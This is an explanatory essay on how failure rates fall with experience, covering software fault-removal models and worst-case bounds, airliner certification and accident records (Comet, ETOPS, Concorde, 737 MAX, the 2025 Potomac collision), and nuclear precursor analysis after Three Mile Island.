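Faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. The faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and engineers remove them. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing one lowers the failure rate by less.

The best-known evidence comes from Adams's analysis of IBM's mainframe software in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). IBM charged customers by machine usage, so Adams could relate faults to running time. Jones (2020) notes in *What do we know about software reliability?* that few other data sets allow this. About a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Among 5,000 machines running continuously, such a fault would appear about once a year and someone would report it, but a customer who installed the repair would gain almost nothing.

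Installing a repair could even increase the customer's failure rate. Suppose the repair has a one in a thousand chance of introducing a fault that causes one failure a year. On average, it adds one failure per thousand years and removes only one per five thousand. Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive repair came from fixing relatively few, frequently triggered faults, which appeared early in the software's service life. Once code had seen hundreds of months of use, a typical customer would do better to correct problems only after they occurred.

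This advice suits faults that are only a nuisance. It is much harder to accept when a rare fault could kill someone, because the first sign of the problem may be a fatal accident. Adams counted all software errors, whatever their severity, and the number of failures a repair prevents is a poor measure of its value if one of those failures would be catastrophic.

### A worst-case bound

Bishop and Bloomfield showed how to put an upper bound on the failure rate of a repaired system without fitting a curve to its past failures. They assume that the operating profile is stable, that engineers correct each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that correcting one fault leaves the others unchanged.

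Consider one fault that causes failures at rate λ while it is present. (This λ belongs to a single fault and is unrelated to Duane's constant.) The chance that it has stayed hidden for t hours is e^(−λt), so on average it contributes λe^(−λt) to the failure rate after that time. After 10,000 hours, a fault that shows itself every 100 hours has almost certainly gone. One that shows itself every million hours is almost certainly still there, but it contributes only one failure per million hours. The worst case lies in between, at a rate of exactly 1/t. Such a fault has a 37 per cent chance of surviving, and it contributes 1/(et) on average, where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more, so with N faults at the start,

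failure rate after t hours ≤ N/(et).

For 100 faults and 10,000 hours, the bound is 100/(2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.0037 failures per hour (one every 272 hours). This bound applies to the expected rate, so an individual system can fail more often.

The bound is usually pessimistic because it assumes that every fault has the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the true failure rate may be about a quarter of the bound if the faults' rates are spread over five orders of magnitude. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (2003), derives a tighter bound for faults whose rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. It cites Mullen's finding that this distribution fits Adams's data better than the one Adams used. For complex software, the tighter bound is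 typically a third to a half of the original.

Slow diagnosis raises the bound. If each fault must cause five failures before engineers can correct it, the bound is five times as high, about 0.018 per hour in the example. A new fault introduced by a repair does lasting damage only if it stays hidden, because further operation limits its contribution in the same way. Just after the repair, however, the system has not yet operated long enough to limit it. A change in the operating profile has a similar effect, because operation in one mode provides little evidence about faults that only another mode can trigger.

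The evidence for the bound is encouraging but qualified. In an experiment on three versions of a program with 31 known faults between them, most of the times between failures were longer than the bound predicted. One was far shorter, and a repair had introduced the fault that caused it. Telephone exchanges in the field sometimes ran more than ten times longer between failures than the bound required, but their reliability appeared to drop when the operator installed new exchanges with different configurations or patterns of use. The researchers assumed that the exchanges had 1.5 times as many faults as people had already found. Nobody has the count of faults already found at the time of release, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that statistical methods can be trusted to estimate how many faults remain.

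### Extrapolating to very low rates

If a system's operating time increases a thousandfold, the worst-case bound on its failure rate falls by a factor of a thousand, while a Duane curve with an exponent of 0.4 falls by a factor of about sixteen. If engineers leave some faults alone and repair the others only partly, as in the handbook's figures, the rate never drops below about a third of its initial value. The Duane curve cannot hold forever in a system with a finite number of faults and perfect repair, because it would eventually rise above the bound. It cannot hold forever under imperfect repair either, because it would eventually drop below the floor set by the unrepaired faults. Early failure data may fit the curve well in both cases, so a good fit is weak evidence about the failure rate far beyond the data.

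More sophisticated models don't solve this, as Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993, because there is too little information. Each failure is a data point, and failures become rarer as a system improves. Demonstrating a given mean time between failures with a growth model can take a test several hundred times that long. This is manageable for modest targets. Littlewood says that engineers can usually get accurate figures from growth data, and can check a model's earlier predictions against later failures to decide whether to trust it. The National Academies panel accepted growth models for planning tests and, if their assumptions hold, for tracking progress. It did not support using them for forecasts without comprehensive validation, which it expected would regularly show that they can't predict reliability beyond the very near future.

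The airliner requirement of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is far outside that range. Suppose a new aircraft type has one potentially catastrophic design fault, and its fleet flies the ten million hours estimated earlier. At the end of the fleet's life, the worst-case bound on the failure rate is still about 37 times the permitted rate. The fault may well cause failures much less often than the bound allows, but flight hours alone are not enough to establish this.

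In machine learning, *reliability growth* on one mix of tasks may not carry over to another. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore builds operating profiles, which describe the mix of tasks a model is used for, into its analysis. It also distinguishes a model's accuracy on a test set from its chance of working without failure over a future period, which is what growth models are meant to predict. Growth models generally assume that engineers can remove one fault without affecting the others. But when developers correct a language model by training it further, they adjust weights that it uses for many other tasks, and this may add or remove faults in those tasks.

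## Airliners: certification before flight, then correction in service

Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer must use analysis, ground tests and flight tests to show a regulator that the design meets published safety standards. The regulator then issues a type certificate, which covers every aircraft built to that design. Once the type is in service, airlines, manufacturers and investigators look for problems that certification missed, and the regulator can order changes to the whole fleet. Flying has become far safer under this arrangement, but because it combines prior demonstration with correction in service, the accident record alone isn't enough to determine which contributed more.

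### The accident record

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT asked how likely a passenger who boards a flight is to die on it. Their 2024 results, as MIT News reported in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, cover accidents and deliberate attacks:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
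| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

By this measure, flying became about 39 times safer in five decades, with the risk roughly halving every ten years. Other measures show less steady progress. The National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) reported only a slight improvement in accidents per departure over the previous 20 years. The two measures can diverge because accidents per departure includes accidents that kill nobody.

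Counts differ even for a single year. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, and ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, include propeller aircraft. The manufacturers count only jets, in Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) and Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026). Their figures for 2025 are:

| Organisation | Flights (millions) | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Deaths |
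|---|---|---|---|---|
| IATA | 38.7 | 51 | 8 | 394 on board |
| ICAO | 38 | 85 | 4 | 387 |
| Boeing | 33.1 | 36 | 3 | 83, including 67 on board |
| Airbus | 35.2 | 6 | 3 | no total given |

Airbus counts only accidents that were fatal or destroyed the aircraft. The large gap in deaths is mostly due to Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed just after take-off in June 2025, killing 260 people. Both manufacturers leave it out because its cause has no official classification yet.

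Single years are also too noisy to show whether safety is improving. According to ICAO, the fatal accident rate fell by 60 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while deaths rose from 296 to 387. Only 72 people had died in 2023 (ICAO 2025). Longer periods are more informative. Boeing finds that the fatal accident rate was 60 per cent lower in 2016–2025 than in the previous decade.

### Four generations of jet

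Airbus sorts jets into four generations by their cockpit technology. The table gives fatal accidents and hull losses (aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair) per million flights, averaged over ten years. The ten-year period ends in 1981 for the first generation and 2008 for the second, when few of those aircraft were still flying, and in 2025 for the third and fourth.

| Generation | In service from | Main change | Fatal accidents | Hull losses |
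|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Early jets with dials and gauges | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Fourth | 1988 | Computerised flight controls | 0.04 | 0.10 |

These averages omit the riskiest part of an aircraft's life, because Airbus starts each curve in the generation's tenth year of service. Allianz's *Global Aviation Safety Study* (2014) observes that aircraft have historically had more accidents when first introduced, and again near the end of their design lives. The Boeing 707 had nine fatal accidents in its first five years. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Within two years, design failures had destroyed four of the 21 Comet 1s, and the rest had been permanently grounded.

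In two of the Comet losses, metal fatigue tore the cabin open in flight. De Havilland had tested a fuselage for fatigue, and it had lasted many times longer than the aircraft that broke up. But engineers had already put the same fuselage under unusually high pressure, which strengthened the metal around the points where cracks would otherwise have started. The test therefore overestimated how long the Comet would last, and engineers discovered the error only after aircraft had failed in service.

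The fourth generation also had early accidents. In 1992 an Airbus A320 descended into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where the same entry set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, which was much steeper. Airbus then changed the display so that the two settings looked different.

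The later record of this generation is long enough to support a strong statistical claim. By the end of 2016 these jets had made 148 million flights, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2016* (2017). By the end of 2025 they had made 293 million, according to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, with no fatal loss-of-control accident on record in the past decade. By the 3/n rule, 145 million flights without such an accident put the rate below about one in 48 million flights, at 95 per cent confidence. (Air India 171 was a fourth-generation jet, so its eventual classification could change this.)

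### Where the improvement came from

Airbus credits much of the improvement to technology, alongside regulation, training and safety culture. Fatal accidents in which a crew flew a sound aircraft into the ground were 87 per cent rarer in the third generation than in the second, after manufacturers added navigation displays and terrain warnings. Fatal loss-of-control accidents were 91 per cent rarer in the fourth than in the third, after computers began to prevent pilots from exceeding the aircraft's limits. The explanation is plausible because these are the accidents the new equipment would be expected to prevent. But Airbus has an interest in this explanation, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Older jets also do different work. Two of the three fatal accidents on Boeing's 2025 list involved freighters more than 30 years old.

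Comparisons between countries suggest that how aircraft are operated matters at least as much as how they are designed. Barnett and Reig Torra found that in 2018–2022, passengers in the least safe group of countries faced 36.5 times the risk of those in the safest, although airlines in both groups buy most of their aircraft from the same few manufacturers. Airlines on IATA's safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Some of that difference may arise because safer airlines find it easier to join the register.

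Official findings on causes also suggest that certification dealt well with mechanical failure. Of the 139 hull losses between 1993 and 2002 with known causes, investigators attributed 67 per cent primarily to the crew and only 12 per cent primarily to the aircraft, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2003). But a finding of crew error can hide a design problem, as it did at Strasbourg.

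Nobody can divide the credit cleanly between experience and technology, because accidents prompted much of the technology. American regulators required ground-proximity warnings after a series of crashes into terrain, and Congress required collision-avoidance equipment after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. The National Research Council observed that lessons learned in service had often improved certification standards. A new aircraft type's certificate therefore rests partly on the operating experience of older types.

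The repair of known faults is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Boeing counts 412 million jet departures from 1959 to the end of 2002 and 998 million to the end of 2025, 2.4 times as many. With the growth exponents that the US Department of Defense considers typical, that increase in experience would make a system 1.2 to 1.6 times as reliable. But the risk of death per boarding fell fivefold between 1998–2007 and 2018–2022, which is faster than any Duane curve allows. The comparison is rough, since the industry is not a single machine and the two sets of figures cover different aircraft. Still, it suggests that replacing old designs and improving training and air traffic control reduced the risk well beyond what repair alone would have achieved.

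### Learning from accidents and from ordinary flights

After a serious accident, an international convention requires the country where it happened to investigate. The investigation is meant to prevent another accident, and the courts assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. This separation allows investigators to criticise the regulator. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, modify or restrict every aircraft of a type. Other countries' regulators usually adopt these directives.

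This process often fails at the first step. IATA finds that countries completed only 63 per cent of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as the convention requires. The figure was 81 per cent in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, and 19 per cent in Africa.

Accidents are now too rare to be the main source of lessons, so airlines also analyse ordinary flights. Onboard recorders store thousands of measurements, and software searches them for events such as excessively fast approaches or steep descents. If crews regularly arrive too high at a particular airport, the airline can see the pattern and change the procedure before an aircraft overruns the runway. *A Safe Flight into the Next Millennium* (Flight Safety Foundation, 1998) records that a commission created by the US Congress emphasised the value of such programmes.

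Flight data show what an aircraft did but not what its crew believed. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA flight 514, approaching Dulles airport near Washington, took a clearance for the approach to mean that they could descend to 1,800 feet immediately. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on that approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

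The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes identifying details and sends out alerts about hazards. The FAA normally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The reports can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is, because people choose which events to report.

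### Twin-engine flights over oceans

The rules for twin-engine aircraft over oceans are the clearest example of regulators accepting operating experience in place of prior proof. From 1953, an American rule kept twins within 60 minutes' flying time, on one engine, of a suitable airport. Regulators feared that the remaining engine would fail before the aircraft could land. Jet engines proved much more reliable than the piston engines that prompted the rule, and in 1985 the FAA began to allow diversions of up to 120 minutes under a scheme called ETOPS. It extended the limit to 180 minutes in 1988.

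Approval depended on service history. The FAA normally expected an engine type to have accumulated about 250,000 hours on the aircraft, and the airline to have a year's experience with that combination. For 180-minute approval, the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns could be no more than about 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours, or one every 50,000 hours.

Suppose that the two engines fail independently at exactly this rate. The chance that one stops in any given hour is 2 × 0.00002, or 4 in 100,000. The chance that the other then stops during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002, or 6 in 100,000. Multiplying these gives about one double failure per 400 million flight hours. Confirming that figure from a record without double failures would take more than a billion flight hours, but 250,000 engine hours should produce about five single shutdowns, enough for a rough estimate of the single-shutdown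 rate.

The calculation assumes that engines fail independently, and regulators knew that one mistake could stop several engines. In 1983 an Eastern Air Lines jet lost oil from all three engines after mechanics refitted a part on each without its rubber seals. The crew restarted one engine and landed. ETOPS rules therefore discourage airlines from having the same person do the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit. The rules cannot remove every shared cause of failure. In 2001 an Air Transat twin-engine jet leaked fuel over the Atlantic, lost both engines and glided to a landing in the Azores.

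Boeing wanted its 777 to cross oceans from its first day in service, which would leave no time to build up a record first. The FAA agreed to consider other evidence. Boeing and its engine supplier studied the causes of past engine shutdowns and designed to prevent them. They ran an engine on the ground through 3,000 simulated flights, and flew a test aircraft on 1,000 flights that included diversions on one engine. They also had to track each problem they found and show that they had corrected it. In May 1995, a week before the aircraft entered service, the FAA approved 180-minute diversions for the version with Pratt & Whitney engines.

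These tests could not statistically replace the missing hours. Even 3,000 simulated flights without a shutdown would show only that shutdowns happen less than about once in 1,000 flights, and supporting a rate of one per 50,000 hours would take 150,000 hours without a shutdown. Engineers still needed operating experience, and most of the remaining confidence came from what they had learned from earlier engines, largely on other aircraft, including older members of the same Pratt & Whitney family.

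That kind of evidence is weaker for newer designs. British Airways chose a new engine, the GE90, for its 777s, and in 1997 it temporarily withdrew the aircraft from transatlantic service because of wear in gearbox bearings. In January 2013, batteries on two Boeing 787s overheated within ten days of each other, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. During certification, Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million hours. If that estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in so little flying would have been about one in 20,000. Nobody had died, but regulators grounded the type until Boeing had redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box.

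### Concorde

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, flew passengers from 1976 until July 2000 without a fatal accident, so its fatal accident rate over that period was zero. On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a metal strip that had fallen from another aircraft. A tyre burst, a large piece of it struck the wing, and fuel pouring from a ruptured tank caught fire. The crash killed all 109 people on board and four on the ground.

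Only 14 Concordes served with airlines, so the clean record covered few flights. Boeing's 2003 summary gives the type 11.63 hull losses per million departures based on this one crash, which implies about 86,000 departures. By the 3/n rule, that many flights without a loss are compatible with a rate of up to 35 losses per million, about 20 times the average for all jets at the time. A type ten times as dangerous as the average jet would have had nearly a one in four chance of the same clean record.

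The tyre record was much more informative. French investigators counted 57 earlier tyre bursts or deflations, of which 12 damaged the wings or tanks and six punctured tanks. In the five years before the crash, tyres burst or deflated about once in 3,000 flights, compared with once in 100,000 on the Airbus A340. After a serious event at Washington in 1979, the manufacturers and regulators introduced stronger wheels and tyres, extra inspections and a system to warn of deflated tyres. These measures made tyre failures less frequent but left the tanks vulnerable when a tyre burst.

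None of the earlier events had started a fire, so it was easy to think the problem was under control. After the crash, engineers lined the tanks with Kevlar, protected the wiring and fitted new tyres that shed smaller pieces when they burst. Concorde returned to service in November 2001 and retired two years later, too soon for its flights to show much about how well the changes worked.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

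The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. Its flight-control software included a function, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During certification, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and counter it within seconds. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor activated MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people.

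The same aircraft had suffered the same malfunction the previous evening. The crew on that flight switched off the electric motor that moves the tail surface and completed the flight, but their report mentioned neither the switch-off nor the stall warning that had continued throughout. As before the TWA 514 crash, one crew had survived the hazard, but the next crew did not learn enough from them.

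Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive with instructions for pilots on responding to a faulty sensor. In December its engineers estimated that, without a correction to the aircraft, about 15 more fatal accidents would occur over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. Fifteen accidents spread over decades and thousands of aircraft meant only a small risk in the next few months, if the estimate was right and the directive worked. On 10 March 2019 MCAS activated on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew could not regain control, and 157 people died.

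The first crash supplied enough data to show that a dangerous fault existed. Investigators identified the function responsible within weeks, and the FAA estimated the harm of leaving it alone. But the emergency repair relied on pilots responding correctly, an assumption the crash had put in doubt. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the type. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and limited how far it could move the tail, and the FAA allowed flights to resume in November 2020.

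Boeing puts the MAX's hull-loss rate through the end of 2025 at 0.27 per million departures, which, with two losses, implies about seven million departures. Because both losses happened in the aircraft's first two years and most of the flying came after the redesign, the average understates the danger of the original aircraft and makes the redesigned aircraft's record look worse than it is.

### Close approaches over Washington

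On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was following a published route that ran beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter near the east bank at the route's maximum permitted height of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a landing jet. The Army helicopter was above the 200-foot limit when the aircraft collided.

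The NTSB then examined records that the FAA already held. Between October 2021 and December 2024, there were 944,179 airline take-offs and landings, and an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 cases, the two aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Airliners' collision-avoidance systems had also issued commands to climb or descend because of helicopters at least once a month since 2011.

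The 15,214 close approaches that ended without a collision provided little reassurance. By the 3/n rule, they put the upper bound on the risk at about one collision per 5,000 close approaches, or one every 13 months at 13 approaches a day. The 85 closest cases deserved particular attention because they showed how often aircraft had come within a few seconds' flying of each other.

The safeguards also depended heavily on crews seeing each other's aircraft. Controllers often let helicopter crews take responsibility for staying clear of a jet once they reported seeing it, and at low altitude the jets' collision-avoidance equipment does not issue instructions to climb or descend. In March 2025 the NTSB called the arrangement an intolerable risk, and the FAA closed that section of the route to most helicopters. In January 2026 the NTSB found that the causes included the FAA's decision to place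 the route so close to the approach path and its failure to regularly review helicopter routes and the available data.

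## Nuclear power: reading precursors after Three Mile Island

A hundred reactors gain only a hundred reactor-years of experience a year, and a single melted core can destroy a plant and force people from their homes. The nuclear industry therefore can't learn from melted cores the way early aviators learned from crashes. It has relied heavily on studying precursors since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which closely repeated an event at another plant 18 months earlier.

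### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The water in the circuit heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to release the pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping.

The relief valve sits on top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the circuit under pressure. Operators judge how full the circuit is from the water level in this tank. With the valve stuck open, the level rose even as the reactor lost water, so the crew wrongly cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the water. After about 20 minutes they stopped the leak by closing a second valve behind the stuck one. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, so its fuel was producing little heat, and the event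 had no serious consequences.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that several people had understood the danger. The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had both investigated the earlier event. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns, but nobody told the plants' operators what to do if the same thing happened to them.

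Devanney's *A Little Background* describes how the warning stalled inside Babcock & Wilcox. In November 1977 an engineer, Joe Kelly, suggested telling customers about the problem. The department responsible for operator training replied that the Davis-Besse crew had acted correctly, since everything had turned out fine. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who led the company's work on emergency cooling, sent a stronger memo, but the company still did not warn its customers.

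On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer as Davis-Besse's. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the crew took this to mean that it had closed. When they saw the pressuriser level rise, they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for over two hours, and part of the core melted. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the crew had left the pumps running. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, titled his own account *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

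A 1975 federal study, WASH-1400, had also pointed to the danger. It calculated the probabilities of many possible reactor accidents and found that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which the NRC concentrated, and could be just as damaging. The Kemeny Commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run.

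The industry could learn from the accident partly because the public harm was small. The damaged fuel released millions of curies of radioactive iodine, but only 13 to 17 curies escaped from the plant. The commission estimated the cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion even if the owner could repair the reactor, which never ran again.

### How a report reaches other plants

According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, utility chief executives set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, before the Kemeny Commission published its final report. The NRC created its own office to analyse operational data. Both could draw on licensee event reports, which plants had been legally required to file since 1975. From 1984 the NRC also required a detailed report on every reactor trip, or rapid shutdown. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*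 (Sattison, 2004) calls compliance "virtually absolute" and attributes this to the NRC's permanent inspectors at each plant and its power to impose severe penalties.

There were too many reports for each utility to study. The NRC noted in 1982 that American plants alone produced several thousand a year. INPO therefore took over the screening through the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network. Its analysts pick out the important events, look for causes that other plants might share, and send those plants a report. Each plant must then work out whether the problem applies to its equipment and procedures. Plants have good reason to take these reports seriously, since the NRC (1999) counts an ignored industry notice as a missed opportunity when it decides on enforcement.

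In March 1978 an operator at the Rancho Seco plant in California dropped a light bulb while replacing it in the control panel, and the resulting short circuit cut power to many of the plant's instruments. Control systems acting on false readings disrupted the feedwater. When the flow returned, it cooled the reactor very quickly while the pressure was still high, which can crack a reactor vessel. The plant reported the event, and analysts later ranked it among the three most serious of the decade. According to *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), it led to better power supplies for such instruments and influenced research on rapid cooling. These changes took time, and in February 1980, nearly two years after Rancho Seco, the Crystal River plant in Florida also lost power to many of its instruments.

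INPO sends teams of its own staff and experts from other utilities to inspect each plant about every two years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Chief executives must attend a meeting to discuss the results. One chief executive told Claims Journal, in *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), that he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear units but knew less about its coal plants.

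Companies accept this scrutiny partly because they share the cost of accidents. The Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. Utilities also insure their plants through a mutual company, so they share property losses. A well-run utility can therefore lose money because of a badly run one, and a serious accident anywhere may bring stricter rules for everyone. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO's rating also affects a plant's insurance premium and coverage. Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* and concluded that INPO had been a powerful force for change.

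INPO keeps its evaluations private, which makes it easier for plants to be candid, as confidential reporting does for pilots. But privacy also means outsiders have to take much of INPO's effectiveness on trust.

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 had precursors too. During tests at the Ignalina plant in 1983, Soviet engineers saw that inserting the control rods could briefly increase a reactor's power instead of reducing it. They had still not corrected this fault when it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl. In 1989 operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), through which they exchange event reports and organise peer reviews.

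### Calculating how close an event came

Most precursors do no damage, so analysts need another way to judge how serious they are. In 1979 the NRC started the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which places real events in a model of how accidents develop. The analyst takes the failures that occurred as given and assigns everything else its ordinary probability of failure, even equipment that worked on the day. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that an event like this one would end with a damaged core.

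Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid while one of its two emergency generators is broken. The other generator starts, and nothing more happens. If such a generator fails one time in 20, and the crew would fail to restore power in time in one of every ten total blackouts, the conditional probability is

1/20 × 1/10 = 1/200, or 0.005.

If both generators had been available and their failures were independent, the probability would have been 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/10, or one in 4,000. The broken generator made the event 20 times as dangerous, although the outcome was the same.

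Some precursors involve broken equipment that nobody needed at the time. For these, the analyst estimates the chance that an emergency would have arisen before the crew repaired the fault. One example appears in the NRC's *Proposed Minutes for the ACRS Subcommittee Meeting on Reliability and Probabilistic Assessment* (1983). In February 1973, a test at the Maine Yankee plant found that ice had jammed the valves that supply emergency water to two pumps. Analysts assigned the fault a duration of 360 hours, or 0.041 years. Suppose a leak that requires these pumps happens once in 100 reactor-years, and the crew has an even chance of freeing the valves in time. The added probability of core damage is then

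0.041 × 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0002, or about one in 5,000.

The result depends heavily on how long the valves are assumed to have been frozen. The ice storm had struck earlier on the day of the test, and if the valves had been frozen for only a day, the result would be one-fifteenth as large.

To estimate an industry-wide rate, analysts add these probabilities and divide by the reactor-years covered. If the two examples were the only precursors in 100 reactor-years, the estimate would be 0.0052/100, or about one damaged core in 19,000 reactor-years. The 3/n rule, applied to the same 100 reactor-years without core damage, gives only an upper bound of three damaged cores per 100 reactor-years. The precursor estimate is much lower because it also uses the model's failure probabilities, so it is only as accurate as those probabilities.

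The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* generally counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage given that event is at least one in a million. It calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000.

### The 1982 estimate and the industry's objection

Minarick and Kukielka (1982) carried out the first large study of this kind, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail, identified 169 precursors and classed 52 of them as significant. From these they estimated the rate of severe core damage at American reactors in that period as 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years.

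The study covered 432 reactor-years, so the upper figure corresponds to about 1.9 damaged cores. Three Mile Island accounted for one, and all the other precursors together accounted for the remaining 0.9. The study's preface questioned whether anyone could say if, in early 1979, such an accident was likely once every four years or once every hundred. It suggested that the estimate might be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

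INPO assembled its own reviewers, who concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high. According to Minogue, who directed the NRC's research office, they thought that the models did not represent the plants' equipment adequately and gave operators too little credit for improvising. For example, where the original analysts had assumed that a crew could not repair a failure in time, INPO sometimes put the chance that the repair would not be made in time at one in ten or one in a hundred.

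Some of this criticism was reasonable, since the models were crude and Minarick himself accepted that dependencies between failures might lower the estimate by a factor of three. But INPO also counted reactor-years up to 1982 without adding any precursors from the later years, which automatically lowers the rate. It also gave credit for repairs made after Three Mile Island, which matter for predicting future accidents but not for estimating the risk in the 1970s.

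The estimates look like this when put on the same scale:

| Estimate | Damaged cores per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Precursors from 1969–1979, as published | 17–45 |
| The same, revised after review | 13–35 |
| The published figures reduced thirtyfold, as INPO proposed | 0.6–1.5 |
| Average of plant models published by early 1983 | 3 |
| Precursors from 1980–1981, preliminary | 2.5 |
| Precursors from 1980–1981, as Sattison reports them | 1.6 |

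Minogue found the precursor estimates "not inconsistent" with the plant models, but only after leaving out Three Mile Island, Rancho Seco and a 1975 cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. He assumed that repairs had dealt with these kinds of events. That may have been fair for the future, but excluding the three worst events made the comparison a weak test of whether the models had been right.

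He considered the ranking of events much more useful than the overall rate. But even the ranking could miss important events. The study gave Davis-Besse's 1977 event a low probability of core damage. When an NRC official questioned this at the February 1983 meeting, Minarick explained that the plant's report contained too little information about the crew cutting back the emergency pumps. Analysts applying this method to the same report before March 1979 would probably have missed the warning too.

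### What has improved since 1980

According to the CSIS slides, a typical American plant had seven automatic shutdowns a year in the 1980s and none by about 2011. Serious precursors also became rarer. Sattison's figures show 33 events with a conditional probability of at least one in 10,000 between 1984 and 1986, and four between 1995 and 1997. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) records only two in the ten years to 2024.

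INPO and the exchange of event reports probably deserve some of the credit. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* cites MIT research from 1998 that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns. But plants also had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns, since even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. The NRC also required many changes to equipment and training after Three Mile Island, and some poorly performing plants closed. These effects are difficult to separate because they all occurred in the same period at the same plants. The gradual disappearance of early faults as plants aged is a less convincing explanation, because Minarick and Kukielka found no relation between a plant's age and its number of significant precursors.

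The number of automatic shutdowns is also an imperfect measure of safety. An operator can lower it by removing false alarms, which saves money and reduces strain on the plant but may have little effect on the chance of a core melting.

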